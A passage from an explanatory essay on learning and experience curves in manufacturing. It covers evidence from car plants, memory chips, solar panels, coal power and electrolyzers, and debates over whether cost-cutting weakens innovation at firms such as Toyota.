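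This explanation makes different predictions from Wright's law when past output is a poor guide to future output. A firm order for 5 million pounds of a new chemical would justify the project before the company had made any, but the company could not justify it for a chemical it was about to discontinue, however much it had already made. A government that guaranteed future purchases could therefore lower costs even if factories learned nothing from production, but a single large purchase with no prospect of another might do little to lower them.

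Goddard's account of growth and machinery is similar, since both research and machines are worth more to a firm that expects to sell more. Lieberman's finding that learning rates in the chemical industry varied with research spending is also consistent with this explanation. But one company's specialty chemicals can't show how common the pattern is, and *What's Experience Got to Do With It* concludes only that learning curves may reflect incentives as much as experience.

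Some of a firm's early progress comes from spending that a learning curve doesn't record. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) pointed out that firms train workers, assign extra engineers and get new equipment running at the start of production, and that this spending has lasting effects. If a firm charges the engineers to overhead, as Boeing did with its planning staff, direct labor appears to fall at no cost. Jovanovic still thought that the large number of examples and experiments favored real learning. The gains ranged from a few percentage points in some individual tasks to tenfold in group activities such as assembling airframes, which suggests that better coordination matters more than individual dexterity.

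### Defects on a car assembly line

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), by Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson, followed one car plant through a production year. The manufacturer had just redesigned the car, changed the layout of the line, installed new equipment and given teams responsibility for groups of tasks. Workers were in effect starting again, so the study could cover the steepest part of the learning curve. The researchers measured defects per car, which affect cost through repairs but are not a measure of it.

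Defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks and much more slowly after that. A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had trained by watching the first shift for a week, and they probably had less experience on average, because senior employees mostly chose the first shift. Yet they began with a much lower defect rate than the first shift had at that point, and their rate stayed lower all year.

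The second shift did not have to repeat most of the first shift's progress, as it would have if that progress had consisted of personal skill. Chicago Booth describes how the plant passed the gains on. Each team handled five consecutive operations and wrote its problems on a whiteboard. Managers visited about every two weeks and decided with the team which problems to fix and how, perhaps by moving tools or regrouping tasks. Many of the solutions were already part of the line when the second shift arrived.

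Two other findings support this explanation. Absences raised defects only slightly, so the plant didn't depend much on particular people. The same stations also tended to have problems on both shifts, although different people worked at them, which suggests that most defects came from the process and not the worker. Levitt, List and Syverson concluded that workers were important in bringing knowledge into the plant but did not retain most of it themselves. This may also help explain why labor turnover was so weakly related to the estimated forgetting in the Liberty shipyards.

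The use of the whiteboards is consistent with both output and time as causes of the fall in defects. Building more cars reveals more problems, but how quickly a manager who visits every two weeks fixes them depends partly on the calendar. Doubling the speed of the line would fill the whiteboards faster without doubling the number of visits. How much faster defects fell would then depend on whether progress was limited by how many problems had been found or by how many people were available to solve them.

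The launch of the car's second and third versions suggests that people's time sometimes limited learning. Each version began with many defects, despite sharing a platform with the first, and defects on the existing cars rose for a while as staff turned their attention to the new one. An engineer who is solving problems on a new model can't improve an old one at the same time, whatever the old model's cumulative output. Adhvaryu, Nyshadham and Tamayo (2021) found that on 120 garment production lines in India, supervisors' attention and control mattered more for productivity than their cognitive skills or length of service, partly because some management practices helped teams learn faster.

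### Learning from competitors

A plant can also learn from cars, chips or chemicals that somebody else made. Irwin and Klenow tried to measure this with quarterly sales by 32 firms over seven generations of memory chips. They defined a firm's experience as

experience = own output + α × (other domestic firms' output) + γ × (foreign firms' output)

with all outputs cumulative. If α and γ are 0, a firm learns only from itself. If both are 1, a competitor's chip teaches it as much as its own.

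They had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model of competition, a firm with a larger share has more to lose from pushing down the price, and therefore keeps a larger margin:

cost = price × (1 − market share / elasticity of demand)

With an elasticity of 1.8, a firm with 18% of the market has a cost equal to 90% of the price. This "cost" is the current production cost of an extra chip minus the future savings it brings through learning, so firms in the model can sell below their current production cost early on.

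Estimated learning rates ranged from 10% to 27% across the chip generations. The weights α and γ averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a company learned a little under a third as much from another firm's chip as from one of its own. Companies still gained most of their experience from their competitors as a group, because competitors together made far more chips than any single firm.

These weights greatly reduce the value of market share. Suppose the industry has made 1,000 million chips, of which the leader made 200 million and its rival 100 million. With a weight of 0.3 on everyone else's output, the leader's experience is 200 + 240, or 440, and the rival's is 100 + 270, or 370. At a learning rate of 20%, the leader's costs are about 5% lower than the rival's, compared with 20% lower on Henderson's reasoning.

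Knowledge spread between firms in different countries about as easily as between firms in the same country, and Japanese firms did not learn faster than others. A government that subsidized its own chip makers would therefore have lowered their foreign competitors' costs as well. Experience also carried over poorly from one generation of chips to the next, with a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven generations. A company that bought market share in one generation would have had to win it again a few years later, much as Abernathy and Wayne warned.

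The size of the spillovers is uncertain. The first set of estimates was too imprecise to be useful, and the more precise weights depend on a simplifying assumption. Irwin and Klenow thought that if this assumption were wrong, the weights would overstate spillovers. They also couldn't tell whether knowledge spread through job changes, joint ventures or conversations between engineers, and they had no data on research done after a chip went into production. If firms that sold more also did more research, as in the chemical company, some of the apparent learning from their own output came from that research.

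### Dividing up the fall in solar costs

Instead of relating total cost to output, an analyst can work out what the product consists of and calculate how much each change saved. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, did this for silicon solar panels, whose cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. In outline, their model is

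cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

Yield is the share of production that isn't faulty. Plant costs include labor, electricity, maintenance and equipment. The model assumes that plant costs per panel fall as plants get larger.

The difficulty is that the savings multiply. Suppose a panel needs 10 grams of silicon at 40 cents a gram, or $4, and later needs 5 grams at 20 cents, or $1. If we count the smaller quantity first, it saves $2 and the lower price saves $1. If we count the price first, the amounts are reversed. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this by using

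saving from a factor = average cost × log(the factor's effect on cost)

The average is logarithmic, meaning that the fall in a cost component is divided by the fall in its logarithm. Here it assigns $1.50 to each factor, regardless of their order.

After 2001, plant costs fell from $2.33 to $0.38 per watt, with a logarithmic mean of about $1.08. The number of panels a typical plant made each year rose 41-fold. With an assumed exponent of −0.27, that increase lowers the logarithm of plant costs by about 1.0. Multiplying this by the mean cost gives a saving of about $1.08 per watt from larger plants, or 36% of the total fall of $3.00.

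| Factor | Change from 1980 to 2001 to 2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel efficiency | 8% to 13% to 15.2% | 24% | 12% |
| Other materials | Cheaper per unit of area | 22% | 14% |
| Silicon price | $126 to $36 to $26 per kg | 18% | 3% |
| Silicon use | Thinner wafers, less waste | 15% | 8% |
| Wafer area | 90 to 156 to 243 cm² | 11% | 16% |
| Plant size | 1 to 13 to 1,000 megawatts a year | 8% | 36% |
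| Yield | 75% to 86% to 95% | 7% | 7% |
| Remaining change in plant costs | | −5% | 4% |

Plant size, the factor closest to Goddard's explanation, accounts for only 11% of the fall over the whole period. That share is low partly because it is calculated in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001, when plants were still small. Learning curves measure percentage changes, and if we weight the two periods by their proportional falls instead, plant size accounts for about a fifth.

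Gregory Nemet's 2006 decomposition attributed 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to plant size, compared with 8% in Kavlak and colleagues' analysis. Different assumptions explain part of the gap. Nemet let every cost fall with plant size, including materials, while Kavlak and colleagues applied economies of scale only to plant costs. Nemet also measured plant size in watts, so a plant that made the same number of more efficient panels counted as larger. Applying Nemet's assumptions to Kavlak and colleagues' figures would raise the share from 8% to about 24%. The remaining 22 points, more than half of the gap, presumably come from different data and other differences in method.

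The decomposition doesn't measure economies of scale independently. It uses an exponent of −0.27, which means that doubling a plant's size cuts plant costs by 17%. That exponent comes from a single comparison of two plant sizes, published in 1997. The decomposition's advantage over a regression is that readers can see and change each assumption.

Kavlak and colleagues grouped the factors by cause. They credited improvements to research if these required a laboratory or experimental production, and to learning by doing if they came in small steps from routine manufacturing. Efficiency, wafer area and silicon use, which they assigned to research, account for 48% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Yield, the main gain from learning by doing, accounts for 7%. Sorting the factors takes some judgment, since an operator's observation may start a research project, but even a generous reclassification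 would attribute only a minority of the savings to learning by doing.

Cheap silicon in the early years is a good example of exogenous progress. Before 2000 the chip industry used more than 80% of the world's purified silicon, and solar companies bought the wafers it rejected. The number of solar panels made can therefore have had little effect on the price of silicon. By 2012 solar cells used about 90% of the silicon, so silicon in the cost model had changed from an outside influence to one that solar demand could affect.

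Larger markets may still have caused much of the decline. Sales paid for private research and made large plants worthwhile, and Kavlak and colleagues conclude that policies that expanded the market played a key role. They could not separate private from public research, so they assumed each produced half of the gains. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap*, objected that the method leaves out chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The objection is reasonable, but the decomposition can show that thinner wafers saved money without explaining why particular people developed them when they did.

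### Coal power and the cost of fuel

A decomposition can also show why a cost stops falling. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* follows American plants from 1882 to 2006. Between 1902 and 1970, the cost of their electricity fell 90%, from about 30 cents to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2006 dollars. More efficient use of coal accounts for 55% of the fall, and cheaper construction for 12%. Another 26% came from running plants for more of the year, as customers bought appliances and demand no longer peaked for a few hours of lighting each evening. This saving did not come from learning to build better plants.

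The gains in efficiency could not continue. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. By the 1960s the average was about 33%, which cut the coal needed per kilowatt-hour by more than 90%. The theoretical limit for typical modern designs is around 46%, so even a plant that reached it would save only another 28%. Average efficiency in the United States has hardly changed since the 1960s.

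The price of coal has gone up and down without a long-term trend. Coal is a traded commodity, so if its price were sure to fall, traders could profit from the decline until it was no longer predictable. Fuel made up 50 to 65% of the cost of electricity for most of the period. If fuel is half the cost and stays constant while everything else follows an 80% curve, the first doubling of output cuts the total by 10%, but the tenth cuts it by only about 2%. A change in the coal price can easily outweigh that, as fuel costs per kilowatt-hour rose by 70% between 1970 and 1974.

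Fuel sets a floor under the cost of coal power, but higher construction costs account for 88% of the increase after 1970. New pollution controls were at least part of the reason construction costs rose. Economies of scale don't explain the history of construction costs very well. By a rough estimate, larger generating units should have cut the cost per kilowatt by about 40% between 1908 and 1970, but it fell by 80%. Between 1989 and 2006, they should have cut it by 39%, but it rose by 45%.

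### Why the curve might be a power law

Cost often falls along a fairly straight line on logarithmic axes, which is surprising with so many causes at work. McNerney and colleagues offered an explanation in their 2011 work on design complexity. In their model, an engineer picks one part of a product and tries a random new version, which also forces changes in the parts connected to it. The engineer keeps the new version only if the combined cost of all these parts falls.

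Improvement slows because a good design is harder to beat. In the simplest case, a part's new cost is equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum. If each part stands alone, halving its cost makes the next success half as likely. If parts come in clusters of three, all three new versions have to be cheap at once, so halving the cost makes the next success only an eighth as likely. For clusters of d parts, the model gives

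cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/d)

With clusters of three, each doubling of attempts multiplies cost by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, which is close to an 80% curve. Products with more tightly connected parts improve more slowly. Abernathy and Wayne described a similar problem at Ford, where one change to the car required many others.

But the model counts attempts, not units of output, so it produces Wright's law only if attempts rise in proportion to production. A company that keeps the same number of engineers however much it sells would instead follow a power law in time.

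*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the learning curve from how often different situations occur. In this model, a worker or factory masters a situation the first time it comes up, and the remaining inexperience is the chance that the next situation will be new. If there are 100 equally common situations, that chance is about 37% after 100 trials, 13% after 200 and 2% after 400. This decline is exponential, much faster than a power law.

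In most complex work, a few situations are common and a great many are rare. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common situation is proportional to k^(−1.5), so that the hundredth occurs a thousandth as often as the first. The factory masters the common ones quickly, but rare ones keep appearing for years. In general, if frequencies are proportional to k^(−(1 + β)), then

chance of a new situation ∝ (number of trials)^(−β/(1 + β))

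When β is 0.5, the exponent is again one-third. Novikov concludes that a curve's shape mainly reflects the task, not the learner. Novikov also finds the same mathematics in the training of language models, with pieces of text in place of aircraft.

Unlike McNerney and colleagues' model, this one gives cumulative output a direct role, because every unit built is another chance to meet a rare problem. It fits the concentration of defects at the car plant, where a fifth of the stations produced 90% of them, but it fits the pace of improvement less well. If workers master common problems first, the worst stations might be expected to improve fastest, but defect rates fell at about the same pace everywhere. However, a bad station may have many different problems, each of them rare.

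The model also leaves out the possibility that solving one problem helps with another, a limitation Novikov acknowledges. It describes inexperience, so to derive cost from it, we have to assume that each unfamiliar situation adds about the same expense to a basic cost that practice can't remove.

Novikov shows that a power law can also result from averaging many learners who each improve exponentially but at different speeds. An 80% curve could therefore come from engineers searching among connected parts, workers meeting rare problems, or a mixture of fast and slow learners. A manager could not tell from even a perfect fit whether to hire engineers, build more units or train the slowest teams.

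### Separate curves for separate components

Forecasters can allow for different causes by giving each part of a product its own curve. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, do this for electrolyzers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They divide a project into the stack (which splits the water), the supporting equipment, and the engineering and construction work. They assume a learning rate of 20% for stacks, because factories mass-produce them, and 10% for the rest. The industry is too young for reliable estimates of either rate.

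The forecaster must also decide which output to count. Stacks come in two main types, alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM), which use different materials and manufacturing processes. The world had about 24 gigawatts of stacks of all types but only about 1 gigawatt of PEM. At a 20% learning rate, halving cost takes a little over three doublings of cumulative output. Cutting the cost of PEM stacks from $600 to $300 per kilowatt therefore requires about $60 billion of spending on stacks if the two types share one curve, but only about $3 billion if PEM has its own.

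In the second case, each doubling takes fewer units because the starting total is smaller, as it was for the first color television tubes, but producers learn no faster. If PEM stacks benefit from knowledge that alkaline producers already have, some of the easy savings may be gone, and a separate curve will predict too large a fall in costs.

For the supporting equipment and construction work, the important choice is whether to assume that learning is local or global. Builders deal with local permits, labor and suppliers, which suggests that each region must gain its own experience, but standard designs and international engineering firms can carry knowledge abroad. Atouife and Jenkins find that this choice changes projected US costs in 2030 by about $215 per kilowatt. Combined with the uncertainty about stacks, it could change the cost of hydrogen by about 75 cents a kilogram. Hydrogen made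 from natural gas costs around a dollar a kilogram.

Learning may also be mixed, with equipment designs improving globally and construction improving locally. Evidence from solar power gives some support to both parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that installation costs converged across countries. But permits, labor and other work on rooftop systems still cost much more in the United States than in Germany or Australia, so the United States has not gained the full benefit of what installers learned in those countries.

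## Does cutting cost weaken innovation?

Abernathy and Wayne concluded from Ford's history that a firm determined to keep costs low loses some of its ability to innovate, and Abernathy extended the argument in his 1978 book, *The Productivity Dilemma*. According to *Perspectives on the productivity dilemma* (Adler, Benner and colleagues, 2009), he conjectured that short-term efficiency and long-term adaptability are inherently incompatible. He also directly linked car makers' economic decline to their efforts to raise productivity.

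The general claim that cutting cost weakens innovation is harder to establish than the cost of Ford's changeover in 1927, because firms get worse at innovating for many reasons, including age, size and bad management. The claim is true only if a firm that works hard at cutting cost innovates less than it otherwise would have.

### How a settled design changes innovation

Abernathy and Utterback built the idea into a model of how an industry develops. When a product is new, nobody is sure what customers want from it. Firms try many designs, build them with skilled workers and general-purpose machines, and charge high prices to the few buyers who badly need the product. In Utterback's account, experience gradually shows which features matter, and a dominant design emerges, such as the sealed cooling unit in home refrigerators. Firms then make enough of one design to justify specialized machines,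 so the major innovations move from the product to the process. Eventually competition shifts to price, changes become as expensive as they were at Ford, and both product and process innovation become incremental.

The model can explain a decline in product innovation without assuming that efficiency harms the ability to innovate. Innovation can slow because designers make the obvious improvements first and customers grow attached to what they know. Lower cost and less product innovation may both result from the settled design, much as falling cost and rising output may both result from the passage of time. It is hard to tell from the history of one industry whether efficiency reduced innovation or the settled design led to both.

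Innovation may also move to other firms. One company's product is often another's production equipment, and Utterback expects equipment suppliers to develop many of the later innovations because they have more to gain from them. A count of innovations at car makers would miss a toolmaker's better welding machine, even if the machine changed how every car was built.

### Certified routines and new patents

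A better test compares firms that pursued efficiency to different degrees. *Process management and technological innovation* (2002) does this for photography and paint companies from 1980 to 1999. Mary Benner and Michael Tushman measured a firm's efficiency efforts by how many certificates it held under ISO 9000, a 1987 standard that requires firms to document their processes and follow them. They measured innovation by patents, which they sorted by how much each one built on knowledge the firm had used in its earlier patents.

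Photography was moving from film to digital technology, while paint makers were mostly cutting costs and reducing solvents. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that photography firms with more certificates produced significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge new to them. Even patents that drew on familiar knowledge for up to nearly 40% of their content became less common relative to those that drew on it for 80% or more. The pattern in paint was similar but weaker.

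Part of the result concerns the mix of patents, which can change even when a firm explores as much as before. If a firm has ten patents in familiar fields and ten in new ones, and better routines raise the first group to thirty, the share in new fields falls from 50% to 25%. In both industries, patents in familiar fields increased along with certification. The drop in the number of wholly new patents in photography is therefore stronger evidence for Abernathy than the change in shares.

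This evidence still isn't conclusive, because firms chose when to seek certificates. A company that had already decided to rely on its film business had good reason to standardize its processes and little reason to explore. The patent measure may also drift over time, since more knowledge counts as familiar the longer a firm has been patenting. Certificates could accumulate only in the later years of the study, so the two could rise together even if neither affected the other. Comparing firms within the same year reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it if some firms patent much faster than others.

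Random assignment would deal with the first objection. In their part of the 2009 review, Benner and Tushman cite a natural experiment by Tilcsik in which industrial engineers were randomly assigned to ISO 9000 training. The training made them more efficient but less creative, especially on uncertain tasks, and the effects were stable over three years. This is good evidence that training in routines can change how people work, but it doesn't measure how much creativity a whole company loses, since a company can train its production engineers but not its researchers.

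Benner also followed photography firms through a decade of the shift to digital technology. In *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, she measured new products instead of patents and found that more process management dampened firms' response to the change. But film companies also had another reason to hesitate, because film was profitable and digital cameras don't use it. A company may be slow because it can't develop the new product or because it would rather not replace the old one.

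Researchers disagree about the general effect. *Process Institutionalization Crowds* cites some researchers who blame ISO 9000 for bureaucracy and inertia, and others who treat adopting it as a form of learning that makes firms better at exploring. ISO 9000 is also an imperfect stand-in for what happened at Ford, because a documented procedure is easier to change than a machine that can bore only one type of engine block and has to be replaced.

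The well-known stories of 3M and Motorola are weaker evidence. 3M adopted Six Sigma, a program for reducing defects through statistical measurement, after James McNerney arrived from General Electric in 2001. His successor, George Buckley, later warned that valuing sameness above creativity could undermine a company like 3M. Motorola, where Six Sigma began, had trouble following up its very successful RAZR phone. Benner and Tushman (2015) say in *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award* that they can't make causal claims from these cases. Motorola's case could also support the opposite view, because the company had practiced Six Sigma for well over a decade before it created the RAZR.

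### Japanese cars

By around 1980, the rivals that most worried Detroit's car makers were Japanese companies, which had lower costs and also redesigned their cars often. If efficiency made car makers rigid, these companies should have been among the slowest to change their products.

*The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), by James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos, gives figures from a survey of development projects in the 1980s. Japanese producers needed an average of 1.7 million engineering hours and 46 months to develop a new car, compared with 3.1 million hours and 60 months for American producers. A Japanese company could redesign a car twice with only slightly more engineering than an American company needed to do it once. After a new model went into production, quality returned to normal in about six weeks at Japanese plants, compared with 11 months at American plants.

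Toyota's methods help explain how a manufacturer can keep costs low while redesigning its products often. A stamping press needs a different set of dies for each part, and changing the dies used to take a day, so a plant had to stamp huge batches of the same part. Ford had saved money by never needing to change over, but Toyota reduced the change to a few minutes. It could then make small batches, which saved money on storing parts and made it cheaper to build several models or replace one of them.

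In a study published in 2000, Daniel Levin found that car reliability improved with time rather than with the number of cars built. If the improvement comes mainly from better engineering and better suppliers, much of it can carry over when a redesign resets a model's output count. A firm would then lose less of its accumulated learning in a redesign than a separate curve for each model would suggest. Levin's finding also fits poorly with Wright's law, at least for this measure of quality.

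### Routines that expose problems

Adler and colleagues disagree, in a review made up of separately signed essays, about why Toyota could both cut costs and innovate. In his essay, John Paul MacDuffie describes jobs at Toyota that were specified in as much detail as early efficiency experts wanted. But line workers and team leaders wrote the specifications, and anyone could propose a change. Toyota compared data from before and after the change, and made it the new standard if it worked. A detailed routine makes this test easier, because nobody can tell whether a change helped when everyone does the job differently.

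Toyota also kept few spare parts. A plant with a large stock can replace a defective part at once and never find out what was wrong. With almost no stock, the defect stops work, and someone has to find the cause. Managers worried when workers stopped the line less often, since this could mean problems were staying hidden. David Brunner and Bradley Staats, in another of the essays, suggest that mature factories should disturb their own processes on purpose, because people learn nothing from a process that always goes to plan. This costs money at first, but the plant can recover that money if it learns enough from the disruption.

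Emi Osono and Hirotaka Takeuchi base their account of Toyota on more than 200 interviews in 11 countries over six years. They found that the company set goals it didn't know how to reach and let employees contradict their bosses. Work on its hybrid car, the Prius, began in 1993. The first engine wouldn't start, and a later prototype moved only a few hundred yards. Few companies organized mainly to avoid variation would have continued the project.

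The Prius also shows a limit of daily improvement. Brunner and Staats point out that radical projects such as the Prius and the Lexus brand came from decisions by senior managers, not from reducing inventory or letting workers stop the line. But MacDuffie thinks small improvements and large jumps come from the same process applied to problems of different sizes. If Brunner and Staats are right, Toyota's factory methods kept the company flexible enough to build new products but did not produce the ideas for them.

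Adler thinks conflict over who benefits from cost cuts is what endangers innovation. Workers will share ideas for saving labor if they trust managers not to use the savings against them. Toyota offered long-term employment, which should help, but its workers also found that their own suggestions could remove the pauses from their day. Under pressure for profit, a system that invites ideas can turn into one that merely speeds up work, and workers stop offering them. On this view, a firm can become more efficient without becoming rigid, depending on how managers pursue efficiency.

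Toyota proves that a manufacturer can both cut costs and innovate, which is enough to refute Abernathy's conjecture that the two inherently conflict. But it can't show how often manufacturers manage both, because the reviewers chose one of the most successful in the world, which many companies have tried to copy.

### Keeping the two activities apart

Benner and Tushman build on Abernathy and Wayne's second remedy by recommending an "ambidextrous" organization. It puts efficient production and exploratory work in separate units with different managers, measures and rewards, and makes the senior team responsible for connecting them. At *USA Today*, for example, only weekly editorial meetings linked the newspaper and the new online business. If the old and new businesses have nothing useful to share, Benner and Tushman would make the new one a separate company.

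By 2015 hundreds of empirical papers had examined such arrangements. Benner and Tushman report that firms that can do both kinds of work tend to perform better, particularly when their markets are uncertain. The direction of causation is again doubtful, because a firm with high profits can afford more exploration. Benner and Tushman also concluded that separation matters most while a new product is still vulnerable. Once the product is established, a firm can combine the two kinds of work again. This partly answers Utterback's worry that the new product must eventually enter volume production, but the firm still has to manage that transition well.

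In his contribution to the 2009 review, Sidney Winter doubts that routine and innovation are so opposed. Musicians and gymnasts become creative through disciplined practice, and organizations may do the same. He quotes Ralph Gomory, then head of research at IBM, who joked in 1983 that there was no innovation in semiconductors because "They just keep doing the same thing over and over." Each generation of chips was a large advance for customers, but the industry produced it through a fairly repetitive process. Whether such a firm counts as innovative depends on whether we judge the effect of its products or the novelty of its methods. Benner and Tushman's patent measure is closer to judging the novelty of methods, so it could classify a very inventive chip maker as one that mostly exploits what it knows.

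The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which had promoted the experience curve, came to a similar position when it reassessed the idea in 2013 for the firm's fiftieth anniversary. It renamed the original kind of experience "fulfilling demand", which means making existing products more cheaply for more people. Companies gain this experience through repetition and small improvements. Many companies, it argued, also need experience in "shaping demand", or creating demand for new products. They gain it by guessing at an unmet need, testing the guess with a product and trying again, and they may have to forget old lessons along the way.

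BCG's main manufacturing example is ARM, which only designs low-power processors and leaves other firms to make them. Its technology was in 95% of smartphones, and its shareholders earned 28% a year over the seven years to 2011, compared with an industry median of −6%. The case shows that a firm can succeed with little production experience of its own, as long as other firms have it.

Henderson had advised firms to buy market share because experience would keep the leader's costs lowest. In its reassessment, BCG conceded that neither kind of experience had ever been enough for a lasting advantage, and that a firm behind on one generation of products could get ahead on the next. Abernathy and Wayne had said much the same in 1974. BCG's examples, however, were successful companies chosen with hindsight. "Experience in shaping demand" is a useful name for a skill, but BCG did not estimate how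 much each new product improves a firm's ability to create another, so the skill has no curve comparable to the one for cost.

### Better products on a cost curve

In BCG's account, a firm that shapes demand jumps from one experience curve to the next. These jumps make the trend in cost hard to measure. Suppose a product costs $100 per unit after the first 1,000 units and $64 after 4,000, which is an 80% curve. The firm then introduces a much better version, which costs $160 per unit after its own first 1,000 units and $102 after 4,000. The cost of each version fell by 36%, but counting them as one product shows cost rising from $64 to $102 as cumulative output doubles from 4,000 to 8,000 units.

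In *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of "learning by doing"* (2017), Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew think something like this happened in India. They used company reports from 1988 to 2012 that list output and prices for more than 2,000 manufactured products. They related each product's price to the firm's own cumulative output and found that the prices of many products rose as output accumulated. The table shows some of their estimates as the change in price with each doubling of cumulative output.

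| Product | Change in price per doubling of a firm's cumulative output |
|---|---|
| Washing machines | −23% |
| Refrigerators | −14% |
| Passenger cars | −11% |
| Helmets | +8% |
| Generators | +35% |
| Material handling equipment | +52% |

Rising curves were more common among makers of industrial machinery and in science-based industries such as electronics and drugs. In every group of industries, firms that spent more on research were also more likely to have them. Dosi and colleagues conjecture that these firms kept improving their products, so the price of a "generator" in later years was for a better generator. The price of one firm's discs jumped in 2000, probably because it had switched from CDs to DVDs.

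Dosi and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, and the link with research is modest. Among machinery makers, a tenfold increase in research spending would reduce the price fall per doubling from 11% to about 5%, and the equation for that group explained less than 5% of the variation in slopes. They also adjusted each price by an index for its own industry, so a rising curve means that a product became more expensive relative to similar goods. Some products in any industry will do so even if all of them are getting cheaper.

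The Indian results provide little evidence about whether efficiency weakens innovation, although they are sometimes read as support for the productivity dilemma. They suggest that innovation can hide efficiency. In three of the four groups of industries, prices fell faster at firms that invested more in plant and equipment, as Goddard would have expected. Many of these firms presumably did research as well.

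One way to handle a changing product is to measure the cost of what it does. Hard drives changed completely between 1984 and 2001, but a gigabyte was the same amount of storage throughout. BCG reports that the cost of hard-disk storage fell by about 50% with each doubling of accumulated production, and that the cost of a gigabyte fell from $80,000 in 1984 to $6 in 2001.

This solution makes the curve harder to interpret. If cost falls 50% with each doubling of cumulative output, such a drop takes nearly 14 doublings, or a 13,000-fold increase in output, so BCG was presumably counting gigabytes rather than drives. But a firm could sell the same number of drives every year, at the same cost per drive, while doubling their capacity annually. Its cost per gigabyte would halve each year as its cumulative output of gigabytes doubled. The chart would show a 50% learning rate, although the factory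 had not become better at making drives. All the progress would come from product innovation, which Abernathy and Wayne expected to end the curve.

Their point about measurement is therefore stronger than their point about organizations. A curve for labor or manufacturing cost needs a stable product, and a curve for performance can continue through product changes only if it includes them in what it measures. Rigidity seems to depend on how a firm cuts its costs. Single-purpose machines made change expensive for Ford, and standardized routines may have kept photography firms close to what they already knew, but quick changeovers lowered Toyota's costs and made it more flexible. The time a factory takes to launch a new model is a better indicator of growing rigidity than the slope of its learning curve.
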